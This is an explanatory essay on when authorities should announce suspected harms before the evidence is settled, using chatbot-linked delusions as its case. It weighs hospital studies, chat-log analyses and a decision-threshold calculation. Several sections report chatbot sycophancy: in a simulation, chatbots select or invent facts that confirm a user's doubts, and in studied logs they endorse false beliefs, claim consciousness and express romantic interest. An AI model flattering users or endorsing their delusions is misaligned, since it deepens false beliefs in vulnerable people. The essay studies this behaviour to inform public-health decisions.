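# When and How Authorities Should Announce Suspected AI Harms Before the Science Is Settled

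## What official statements about harm are, and who makes them

In an official statement about harm, an authority tells the public that a product may injure them, that it does injure them, or that the evidence did not support an earlier suspicion. Medicines regulators issue such statements routinely, while public health services, auditors and international bodies do so less often. Deciding whether to issue one is hard early on, when reports of an injury have begun to arrive but researchers still disagree about whether the product causes it, how it does so and how many people it affects. An authority that stays silent may leave people exposed, but a warning may frighten them away from something harmless or useful.

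Chatbot-linked delusions are a current case. The American psychiatric manual, as cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Journalists and doctors have described people whose delusions began, grew or took shape during heavy chatbot use, including the ChatGPT users in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026). *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, and the press had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

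Newspapers call this "AI psychosis". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) also use the phrase in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, but they point out that it is not a formal diagnosis and that the idea is provisional. Most of the evidence consists of press accounts, descriptions of single patients and early hospital data. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reported in October on one hospital study, in which 61% of the cases at a medical centre were people in their first episode of psychosis. An agency reviewing this evidence has to decide whether to make a statement and, if so, what kind.

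### Cases, rates and causes

Suppose a bakery starts selling a loaf advertised as gentle on the stomach, and a local doctor sees a customer who ate it and spent the night in pain. If the doctor writes this up with the patient's history, the timing and the test results, the write-up is a case report, a detailed account of one patient. It shows that someone can eat the loaf and then be in pain, but not how often that happens.

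Stomach pain is common, and some customers would have had it whatever they ate. The background rate is how often the harm would occur in the same people without the product. If that rate is 20 in every 1,000 customers per week, then about 20 cases a week among 1,000 customers is what we would expect if the bread were harmless. If the doctor instead counts 40, twice the rate in the rest of the town, then pain and the loaf are associated, meaning that they occur together more often than chance predicts. The bread could still be harmless, because a loaf sold as gentle attracts people with delicate stomachs, whose background rate is higher than the town's. The loaf is a cause only if changing it would change the number of people with stomach pain.

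The town's health inspector can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, where the inspector warns people about harmless bread, the baker loses business, and some customers go back to bread that suits them worse. The other is a missed harm, where the inspector says nothing about contaminated flour. Collecting more evidence would make both errors less likely, but customers keep eating the bread in the meantime.

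The same reasoning applies to chatbots. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who became severely manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He believed that he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. The case is good evidence that mania can follow heavy chatbot use. But first manic episodes often occur at about that age in people who have never used a chatbot, and the background rate can't be estimated from one patient. There is also a parallel to the delicate stomachs. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable are drawn into heavy use, which then makes their condition worse.

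### How a chatbot's agreement could feed a delusion

The suspected mechanism is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It arises partly because developers train their models towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Chandra and colleagues modelled this mechanism mathematically. Their imaginary user starts out thinking that vaccines are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more she leans towards one answer, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then chooses between two facts, such as a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a news story about a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot passes on one at random, but a sycophantic chatbot that has just heard her express doubt passes on the allergic reaction, or invents a study that did find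 a link. She takes the reply as an impartial sample of the evidence, becomes a little more doubtful, and so is more likely to voice doubt in the next round.

With the probabilities Chandra and colleagues chose, each confirming reply multiplies the odds of the false belief by 1.5, so an undecided user who receives twelve more confirming replies than disconfirming ones becomes more than 99% certain of it. She reasons perfectly throughout, but the selection of facts she receives misleads her. Restricting the simulated chatbot to true facts made these spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose true facts that suited her.

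A simulation can show that the loop is possible, but not how often real people fall into it. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in the logs of 19 users who reported harm, but they had no unharmed users for comparison. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) emphasizes the lack of doubt in these conversations. Friends, relatives and clinicians often question a strange idea when they hear it, but a user who talks mainly to a chatbot may encounter very little doubt.

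### The ladder of statements

Authorities can issue several kinds of statement, which differ in the strength of their claims and in what the authority must do next.

The most cautious official statement is the signal notice. A signal is early, unconfirmed information suggesting that a product may cause a harm, and in a signal notice an authority announces that it is investigating, without making any claim about cause. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates and monitors medicines for the European Union, did this in July 2023 for GLP-1 drugs, the diabetes and weight-loss medicines sold under names such as Ozempic and Wegovy. Iceland's medicines agency had raised reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury among users. EMA (2023) disclosed that regulators were analysing about 150 such reports, set against more than 20 million patient-years of use (a patient-year is one patient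 taking the drug for one year). It added that the cause might be the drugs, the patients' underlying conditions or something else.

Those figures come to roughly one report for every 130,000 patient-years. The low rate is little reassurance, because suicidal thoughts are far more common than that in any large population and most are never reported to a regulator. The useful comparison is with similar people who did not take the drug, and the EMA did not offer one in July 2023. It told patients to keep following the approved instructions and to report side effects, and it committed to complete its inquiry. It expected to finish that November but did so the following April, when its safety committee decided that the evidence did not support a causal association, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024).

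A 2007 US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, to post a quarterly list of potential signals from its database of side-effect reports. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug means only that the agency has identified a potential signal and is evaluating it, and that the agency is not suggesting that doctors or patients stop using the drug. Under the staff rules in FDA (2025), most companies get at least 72 hours' notice, and the list appears about 90 days after the quarter ends, so a signal can be about six months old before the public sees it. The entry stays up until the agency decides that no action is necessary or takes action, which can mean a new label, a demand for more data, or suspension or withdrawal from the market. The list covers only drugs and biological products,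 so a general-purpose chatbot could not appear on it.

An advisory goes further by describing a risk and recommending precautions. The example closest to chatbots is the *Surgeon General’s Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published on May 20, 2026. The surgeon general heads the country's uniformed public health service and is by custom the government's public voice on health. HHS acknowledged that it had done no formal systematic review of the evidence on children and screens, that most of the research was observational, and that studies had found "positive, negative, mixed, or no effects". It still judged that there was enough evidence of potential harm to act, and it invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that action need not wait for complete evidence. It included chatbots among the screens covered and named AI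 companions as an emerging concern. An authority that issues an advisory commits itself to a judgement about what people should do now, but nobody is legally required to follow it.

The label on a US Surgeon General's publication roughly indicates how much work went into it. HHS's *Reports and Publications* describes a Surgeon General's Report as a comprehensive scientific review by experts, a Call to Action as a science-based summary meant to prompt a response, and an Advisory as typically shorter than either and calling for the public's immediate attention.

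In an evidence review, an authority gathers the relevant studies, weighs them and publishes the result whichever way it comes out, so it has to be ready to drop a warning of its own. On January 13, 2026, FDA (2026) announced that its review of GLP-1 drugs had found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and it asked manufacturers to remove the warning from their labels. According to The Washington Times (2026), the agency had examined 91 trials in which 60,338 people took the drugs and 47,572 took a placebo. The placebo groups supplied the background rate that the 2023 reports lacked. Trials can still miss rare events, but the FDA also had health records and insurance claims covering 2,243,138 people newly taking either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug. The Medical Letter reports that intentional self-harm was no more likely with GLP-1 drugs.

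A causal declaration is an official finding that the product causes the harm. The best-known example dates from January 11, 1964, when the US surgeon general, Luther Terry, released an advisory committee's report on smoking. The committee drew on more than 7,000 articles. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, it concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men and a "probable cause" of it in women. The strength of a causal declaration can therefore differ by disease and by group of people. The authority risks its credibility by making a factual claim that later research can contradict. The declaration also makes inaction harder to defend, and the 1964 committee itself called for "appropriate remedial action".

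A compulsory label is a warning that the law requires a manufacturer to print, even if the manufacturer disagrees with it. In 1965 Congress ordered one for cigarette packages, with the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The label was a stronger measure than the committee's statement but made a weaker claim. Requiring a label commits the government to enforcing it and, in principle, to revising it.

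Authorities do not always climb this ladder in order. The GLP-1 weight-loss drugs carried a suicide warning from the day of their approval, years before the European signal, because regulators had seen such events with older weight-loss medicines, as KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* explains. The same substances sold for diabetes had no such warning, so for a time the US label for Wegovy warned of suicidal thoughts while the label for Ozempic, which contains the same drug, did not.

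### Who issues them

Medicines and device regulators such as the FDA and the EMA have the most power over products. They can demand data, change labels and take a drug off the market, and they receive reports from doctors, patients and companies all year round. But these powers cover only the products they regulate. The FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, and people mostly turn to general-purpose chatbots that nobody submitted for approval as a treatment.

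Public health services can address the whole population about any hazard, from tobacco to loneliness, but they mostly rely on persuasion. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, also relies mostly on persuasion. It can declare an international health emergency and publish guidelines, and its cancer agency grades substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. National governments decide how to respond.

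Auditors, by contrast, ask whether the government is managing a harm. On November 20, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health. It describes sycophancy plainly: chatbots "tend to be agreeable and flattering" and reinforce the user's perspective. The GAO cannot regulate chatbots, but it can tell legislators that no chatbot has been approved.

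AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models and study how they fail. They know the product far better than a health agency does, but they have no stream of reports from patients and write mainly for governments and developers. Prosecutors also make official statements about harm. In December 2025, as Moore and colleagues note, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Such a letter puts legal pressure on companies but is not a scientific finding.

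Professional associations such as the American Psychological Association (APA) are membership bodies, though they are easy to mistake for public authorities, particularly when their names begin with "American". The APA publishes an ethics code and practice guidelines for psychologists, lobbies on their behalf and runs a magazine. In September 2026 the magazine carried *Understanding “AI psychosis”*, about psychologists pressing for safeguards. An association can speak quickly because it has no statutory procedure to follow, and its members see patients. It cannot order a company to hand over data or print a warning, and no law obliges it to publish a signal or report how an inquiry ended. Its members also have a professional interest in whether people turn to chatbots for help with their problems.

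Government bodies answer to legislatures and courts, which gives their statements legal weight and exposes them to politics. The US screen-time advisory of May 2026 opened with a letter from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The country had no surgeon general at the time, according to The Star's *A vacant surgeon general's office issues a warning about screen time* (2026).

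## Taking stock of the evidence on chatbots and delusions

Any body that makes a statement first has to work out what the evidence supports. Newspaper stories, users' accounts, hospital notes, company statistics and model experiments on chatbots and delusions help answer different questions, so an agency that simply adds them together will overstate its case.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and delusions are one of its symptoms, alongside hallucinations and disordered thinking. Chatbot use might start a psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen one that had already begun, or only supply the content of a delusion in someone who was going to fall ill anyway. In the last case, the person might believe that a chatbot is conscious instead of believing that the neighbours are listening through the walls. People have long built delusions out of the technology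 around them. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of an imagined "influencing machine" joined to the patient's bed by invisible wires, and radio, television and satellites later appeared in delusions too.

If chatbots cause psychosis, every heavy user has a reason to be careful. If they worsen existing psychosis, the people to warn are mainly those already ill or at risk, and their families. If they only shape the content of delusions that would have occurred anyway, a warning would protect hardly anyone.

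### People who came forward

Most of what the public knows comes from the press. Chung, Bernier and Hudon's *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* examines 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, which cover only 36 cases. The paper identifies the main evidence behind about 60 of the articles, which was chat logs or screenshots for 34 and a police or medical document for one. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any other explanation for what had happened. Many stories followed lawsuits, so the amount of coverage partly reflects how many families went to court. The coverage was also mostly about a different harm, since 35 of the 61 articles with a clear outcome concerned a suicide. An agency can use press stories as leads, since they contain names, dates and logs that it can ask to see, but it can't use them to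 estimate how many people have had delusions.

Support groups hear from people the press never covers. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 written by users and 90 by relatives, partners and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the belief. The raters agreed only moderately about whether delusions were present (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), because a short account written afterwards often doesn't show how firmly the person held the belief.

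The questionnaire also influenced the results. It asked relatives directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 47 of the 102 accounts with delusions. It did not ask relatives about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and they mentioned one in 8 of their 90 accounts, compared with 52 of the 95 accounts from users. The overall share with an earlier diagnosis, 32%, is therefore probably too low, which matters for judging whether chatbots make healthy people ill. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and warn against reading them as evidence of prevalence or cause.

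Chat logs are better evidence of what happened, because nobody has to remember what the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 users' logs, using a language model to label the messages and spot-checking its work. But the sample had no unharmed users, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the logs cannot be used to estimate what share of heavy users become deluded.

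These sources also overlap. The Human Line Project collected the 185 accounts, passed on some of the chat logs and keeps the tally of almost 300 cases that Chandra and colleagues cite. Some people who gave their logs to researchers had also given them to journalists. An agency that treats the press cases, the survey and the logs as separate confirmations may count some people three times.

### Hospital records

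Researchers who search hospital records know how many patients their cases came from. In Denmark, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, a team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions, and others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the search missed anyone whose use was not recorded. The number of such notes rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks this was partly because staff had become more aware of the technology. The team stressed that the study does not show a direct causal link. Østergaard still argues that researchers know enough to urge caution on people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which is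 a claim about worsening an existing illness rather than starting one.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) conducted the American hospital study that made the news in October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI, then read the notes and discarded irrelevant mentions, which left 73 people. For 17 of them the mention was innocuous, such as using ChatGPT to look for recipes. Another 28 had delusions that featured AI but no record of chatbot use in their notes, which suggests that AI can supply the content of a delusion without a conversation taking place. The remaining 28, or 0.013% of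 all the patients, had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis, and the researchers classified these as cases of "AI psychosis".

Two raters then sorted the cases of "AI psychosis" by the chatbot's role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the object of the delusion in 6, and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3. One case fitted no category. So more than three years of records from a large medical centre contain three possible cases of a chatbot making a healthy person psychotic.

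Even those three are only candidates. Patients entered the "AI psychosis" group only if their notes indicated that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, so the definition includes a judgement about cause. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) also reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt examined the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. Those patients were presumably included in the count, so it can't independently test the suspicion they prompted.

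Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with innocuous mentions and 8 of the 28 with AI only in their delusions. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. The difference could also come from how staff write notes. They take a full history and look for a trigger when they meet a new patient, whereas an innocuous mention, such as a remark about recipes, is more likely to turn up in the file of someone they have seen for years. Patients in a first episode of psychosis may also have had earlier psychiatric problems. Of the first 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital.

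Bergson and colleagues also point out that staff documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a record of sycophancy. That period covers about 23 of the study's 40 months, and ChatGPT's audience grew throughout the study, so staff would probably have documented most of the cases then whichever model people were using.

### Percentages that seem to agree

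OpenAI can observe far more users than any hospital. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is roughly 560,000 of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and note that nobody outside the company has validated OpenAI's figure.

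Bergson and colleagues wrote that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, but the two percentages measure different things. If they measured the same thing, their agreement would be valuable, because a hospital and a company would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

| Source | Share | Cases | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes describe harmful chatbot use | Everyone receiving mental health care at one medical centre | 40 months |
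| Aarhus University | 0.07% | Patients whose notes suggest harmful chatbot use, with any diagnosis | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region | 33 months |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | All users active that week | One week |
| OpenAI | 0.01% | Messages with such signs | All messages | Not stated |

The Vanderbilt figure is close to OpenAI's figure for messages, but one person can send thousands of messages. OpenAI's figure for users is five times the Vanderbilt figure and covers a single week. If all the Vanderbilt patients had used ChatGPT and shown signs at OpenAI's rate, about 150 would have done so in any one week. Bergson and colleagues found 28 in 40 months. People in psychiatric care should also show signs of psychosis more often than the general public, which makes the gap wider.

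The two also count different events. OpenAI counts a person who was already psychotic and writes to the chatbot about it, whereas Bergson and colleagues count only patients whose chatbot use made them worse. They describe their rate as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by everyone who received mental health care. Dividing by patients with a psychotic disorder, a much smaller group, would have given a higher rate.

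The Danish share matches OpenAI's share of users exactly, but the match is equally meaningless because most of the 38 Danish patients had something other than delusions. Two rates that are both small fractions of one percent can be similar by chance.

OpenAI's figure is also uncertain. The company warned that the estimate might change materially, and it compared its system to a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose 100 people in a million have a disease, and a test catches all of them but also wrongly flags one healthy person in every thousand. The test will flag about 1,100 people, of whom about 1,000 are well. OpenAI wrote that it had to tolerate some false positives, but it did not publish their rate. If its system wrongly flagged 7 users in 10,000, the estimate would be 0.07% even if nobody was ill.

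### How many cases coincidence would produce

Some people who use a chatbot every day will develop psychosis for unrelated reasons, and the rate of new cases from before chatbots were widely used allows a rough estimate of how many. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). A person-year is one person observed for one year.

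If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users fell ill at that rate, the expected number of first episodes would be

800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 a year,

or about 4,100 a week. The confidence interval gives a range of 176,000 to 254,000 a year. All of these people would develop a psychotic disorder while using ChatGPT even if the product had no effect on anyone's mind.

The estimate is rough, and the real number could be much higher or lower. Of the 177 studies that Jongsma and colleagues included, 140 came from Europe, but ChatGPT has users around the world. Rates differed so much from place to place that Jongsma and colleagues put more weight on the variation than on the average. Studies based on population registers, which cover all contacts with a health system, found much higher rates of several disorders than studies that counted people arriving at a clinic. Men and young adults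 have higher rates than the average, so a user base with many young men would have more cases. The rate also omits relapses in people who were already ill.

Few of those 213,000 people would resemble the cases in the news, because most of them would use ChatGPT only occasionally. If, for illustration, one user in a hundred talks to it for hours a day, that is 8 million people, about 2,100 of whom would have a first episode each year by coincidence. Many of their logs would be full of delusional talk, because people who are becoming psychotic tend to discuss their beliefs with whoever is available. The Human Line Project's count of almost 300 cases is well below 2,100, so it does not by itself show that chatbots cause psychosis.

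The same arithmetic means an agency cannot conclude that chatbots are harmless. If heavy use raised those 8 million people's risk by half, it would cause more than 1,000 additional first episodes a year, each devastating for a family, and the expected total would rise from about 213,000 to 214,000. Nobody could detect that increase in a total whose uncertainty spans almost 80,000 cases, so a serious harm might not show up in any national statistic.

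Background rates also help interpret OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people a week. It is far larger than the 4,100 first episodes expected each week, but the difference is not an estimate of harm, because OpenAI's figure includes more than new cases. An episode of psychosis lasts for weeks or months, so the same person can appear in many weekly counts. The figure also includes people with a long-standing illness, who greatly outnumber new cases, as well as people with mania and any false positives.

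### What the chatbot contributes

Coincidence could explain the number of cases, but not what the chatbot writes. In the Stanford logs, Moore and colleagues found that 37.5% of the chatbot's messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could cause long conversations or result from them.

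In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs to test whether the chatbot merely echoes a user whose beliefs would have developed the same way without it. They built a statistical model that uses all earlier messages, giving recent ones more weight, to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it predicted the user's messages much less well (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but faded within about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

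This is the best existing evidence that influence runs in both directions, but it shows prediction rather than causation. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that something they did not measure could drive both sides. For instance, they coded each message as a yes or a no, so a tentative belief counts the same as a fierce one. If a chatbot responds to growing conviction in the user's wording, its replies will appear to predict the user's next message, even if the conviction would have grown anyway.

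Experiments on the models avoid that problem because researchers control everything the model reads. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users in the Stanford logs. The researchers had newer models write their own reply to each user message, and another language model judged which of 16 behaviours each reply showed. Fourteen of the behaviours are worrying, such as expressing romantic interest in the user, and the other two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are protective. In the original conversations, 86% of replies fell into the delusional category, which includes endorsing a false belief and claiming to be conscious. The figure was 16% for GPT-5.4, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for one version of Grok 4.20.

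Part of this improvement is only apparent, because the researchers chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and almost any second attempt would look better. When they gave the same conversations again to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its score fell from 86% to 50% although the model had not improved. GPT-5.4's 16% is still far below that, so some of the progress is real. But newer models were not consistently better than older ones across companies or behaviours. Models also behaved worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%.

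Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, also studied conversation history. They wrote a simulated user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns, as 404 Media reported. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini performed worse than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives a reason for using long conversations: each reply can look harmless while the whole conversation shows someone breaking down. It also notes that Nicholls and colleagues tested only five models and no delusions about the AI itself.

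Model tests show what a chatbot writes under given conditions, so they are good evidence of a hazard, but they can't show how those replies affect the person reading them. The users in *DelusionEval* had written their messages long before the new replies existed, so nobody knows whether a better reply would have changed their minds. Testers also usually send messages through the interface that companies provide for software developers, while ordinary people use an app, which may behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two because researchers almost never test the app.

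### Deciding what counts as a case

Any count of cases depends on a definition, and researchers disagree on one. The term "AI psychosis" has the advantage of being familiar to the public. Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case for recognising a distinct condition. Doctors might spot a pattern they would otherwise miss, researchers could use shared criteria, regulators could log cases as they log the side effects of medicines, and companies would come under pressure to act. They compare it with gaming disorder, which drew attention to problem gaming and which the World Health Organization added to its diagnostic manual in 2018. They also argue that the way these delusions develop may be new, since chatbots, unlike television, can elaborate on a user's theory.

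The case against recognition is currently stronger. The evidence is limited, and a formal label could make a handful of anecdotes look like an established disease. Existing diagnoses can already record chatbot use as something that triggered or prolonged an illness. The name also implies that AI is the cause, which nobody has shown, and it could stigmatise patients. "Psychosis" is inaccurate too, because it suggests hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions. Most reported cases involve delusions, while hallucinations are rare and disordered thinking is not prominent. Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical pattern because it describes an association without asserting a cause. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, also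 treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description, and adds that the evidence so far can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The number of cases found depends on how they are defined. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reserves "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together over sustained use. The Vanderbilt raters had a nearly identical category, "coauthor", and put no one in it, yet the Stanford logs contain many examples. This is probably because a psychiatrist's notes record that a patient believes the chatbot is alive, but seldom record the months of dialogue behind the belief. Hospital records will therefore show few cases under a definition that depends on the dialogue, however common such cases are.

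The safest working definition for an agency is false fixed beliefs that begin, grow or take shape during heavy chatbot use. This definition describes what a clinician can observe without assuming a cause, so it will include people whose illness has nothing to do with the chatbot.

### Studies that would answer each question

To learn whether chatbots start psychosis, researchers need to compare new cases among heavy users with new cases among similar people who use chatbots little. They need to measure use before any symptoms appear, because people at the onset of mania sleep less and talk more, so heavy use can be an early symptom. At the background rate Jongsma and colleagues found, researchers would need to follow about 90,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk, and about 1.6 million in each group to detect a 20% increase. Health services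 hold the diagnoses and companies hold the records of use, so neither can do this study alone. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports of harm, including uncertain cases, with health authorities and independent researchers.

OpenAI may also be able to run a quicker test. In April 2025 the company acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues found that most harms with a reported start date began between April and September of that year. This could reflect growing use, and the reporting form opened in August 2025, so it would tend to attract people with recent experiences. But if OpenAI knows which users received the update and when, it could compare signs of delusion in the same people before and after. A rise that followed the update and subsided when the model's behaviour changed back would be much harder to explain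 by coincidence.

It is easier to test whether chatbots worsen an existing psychosis than whether they cause a first episode, because relapses are far more common and a trial could therefore be much smaller. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that made a chatbot encourage delusions would be unethical, but this objection does not apply to reducing exposure. Researchers could randomly assign patients leaving hospital to ordinary care with or without help limiting their chatbot use, and then count relapses. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, already recommends that doctors explore such limits with acutely ill patients, so the trial would test advice that clinicians are starting to give.

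So far, the evidence on whether chatbots worsen delusions consists mainly of individual histories, which rarely isolate the chatbot's effect. In one case report, the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Augustin and colleagues describe the first published clinical case of new psychosis linked to a chatbot, in which the patient relapsed after going back to it. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which makes the relapse much weaker evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

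To find out whether chatbots supply only the content of delusions, hospitals would have to ask every new patient with psychosis the same questions about AI, whether or not the patient brings it up. Bergson and colleagues recommend asking such questions routinely, and Au Yeung and colleagues propose adding a "technological history" to psychiatric assessments. Researchers could then compare patients who talked at length with a chatbot to patients of the same age and diagnosis whose delusions concern something else. If chatbots supply only the content, the two groups should hold their beliefs with similar conviction, reach hospital at a similar point in their illness and recover at a similar rate.

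## Deciding whether to speak or wait

Researchers have not yet run the studies that could show whether chatbots start or worsen psychosis, and the largest would take years. Meanwhile, an authority has to decide whether to say anything. How sure it should be before speaking depends on how much damage a false alarm would do compared with a missed harm, and a short calculation makes that comparison exact.

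### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the harm is real, given the evidence so far. If the authority issues a warning and the harm is real, the warning brings a benefit B, which is the injury it prevents minus whatever people give up by heeding it. If the harm is not real, the warning has a cost C, such as needless worry or the loss of something useful. Silence changes nothing, so it scores zero. The expected value of the warning is

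p × B − (1 − p) × C.

The authority should speak when this is above zero, that is, when pB is greater than C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the rule is to speak when

p > C ÷ (B + C).

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) applies the same method to a skater deciding whether to trust the ice on a lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would dislike a soaking as much as they would enjoy the skating. Because the stakes are equal, the skater should try the ice if the chance of it holding is above 50%, and they put that chance at 80%. Jeffrey also pointed out that such choices depend only on the ratios between the stakes. An authority therefore needs to judge how many times worse a missed harm would be than a false alarm, but it doesn't need to put a dollar value on a psychotic episode.

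The stakes differ at each rung of the ladder. The numbers below are invented, and only their proportions matter. A mistaken signal notice wastes a little of clinicians' time (C = 1), while a correct one prompts them to ask patients about chatbots and catch some cases early (B = 20). A public advisory reaches more people, so it does more good if it is right and frightens more people away from a useful product if it is wrong. Courts and legislators act on a causal declaration, so a false one would greatly harm the product's users and the authority's credibility.

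| Statement | C | B | Better than silence if p is above | Better than the rung below if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal notice to clinicians | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | – |
| Public advisory | 10 | 40 | 20% | 31% |
| Causal declaration | 90 | 60 | 60% | 80% |

The notice is worth issuing at a probability of about one in twenty, well below the level that would justify an advisory. The last column matters because an authority can choose among several statements. Moving up from the notice to the advisory adds 20 to the benefit and 9 to the cost, so the move is worthwhile only when p is above 9 ÷ 29, or 31%. At a probability of 25%, the advisory has an expected value of 2.5, which is better than silence, but the notice is better still at 4.25.

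An authority has to run the calculation separately for each claim it might make. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that chatbots worsen existing psychosis and a 15% chance that they start psychosis in healthy people. With the stakes in the table, it should issue an advisory about the risk to people who already have a psychotic illness, but only a notice about the risk to everyone else. Given the Vanderbilt cases and the Stanford logs, a probability below 5% for the first claim would be hard to defend.

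B and C are harder to estimate for a real advisory. Take the earlier illustration of 8 million heavy users among whom chatbots cause about 1,000 additional first episodes a year. Suppose an advisory persuades one heavy user in ten to cut back, which prevents 100 episodes. It also leaves 800,000 people using a chatbot less than they would like, whether or not the harm is real. The threshold then depends on how many people cutting back for a year the authority would accept to prevent one episode, which no study of chatbots can determine. If it would accept 20,000, preventing the 100 episodes is worth 2 million people cutting back, so B is 2 million minus 800,000, C is 800,000, and the threshold is 40%. If it would accept 100,000, the threshold drops to 8%. If it would accept fewer than 8,000, the advisory would do more harm than good even if the authority were certain the harm was real.

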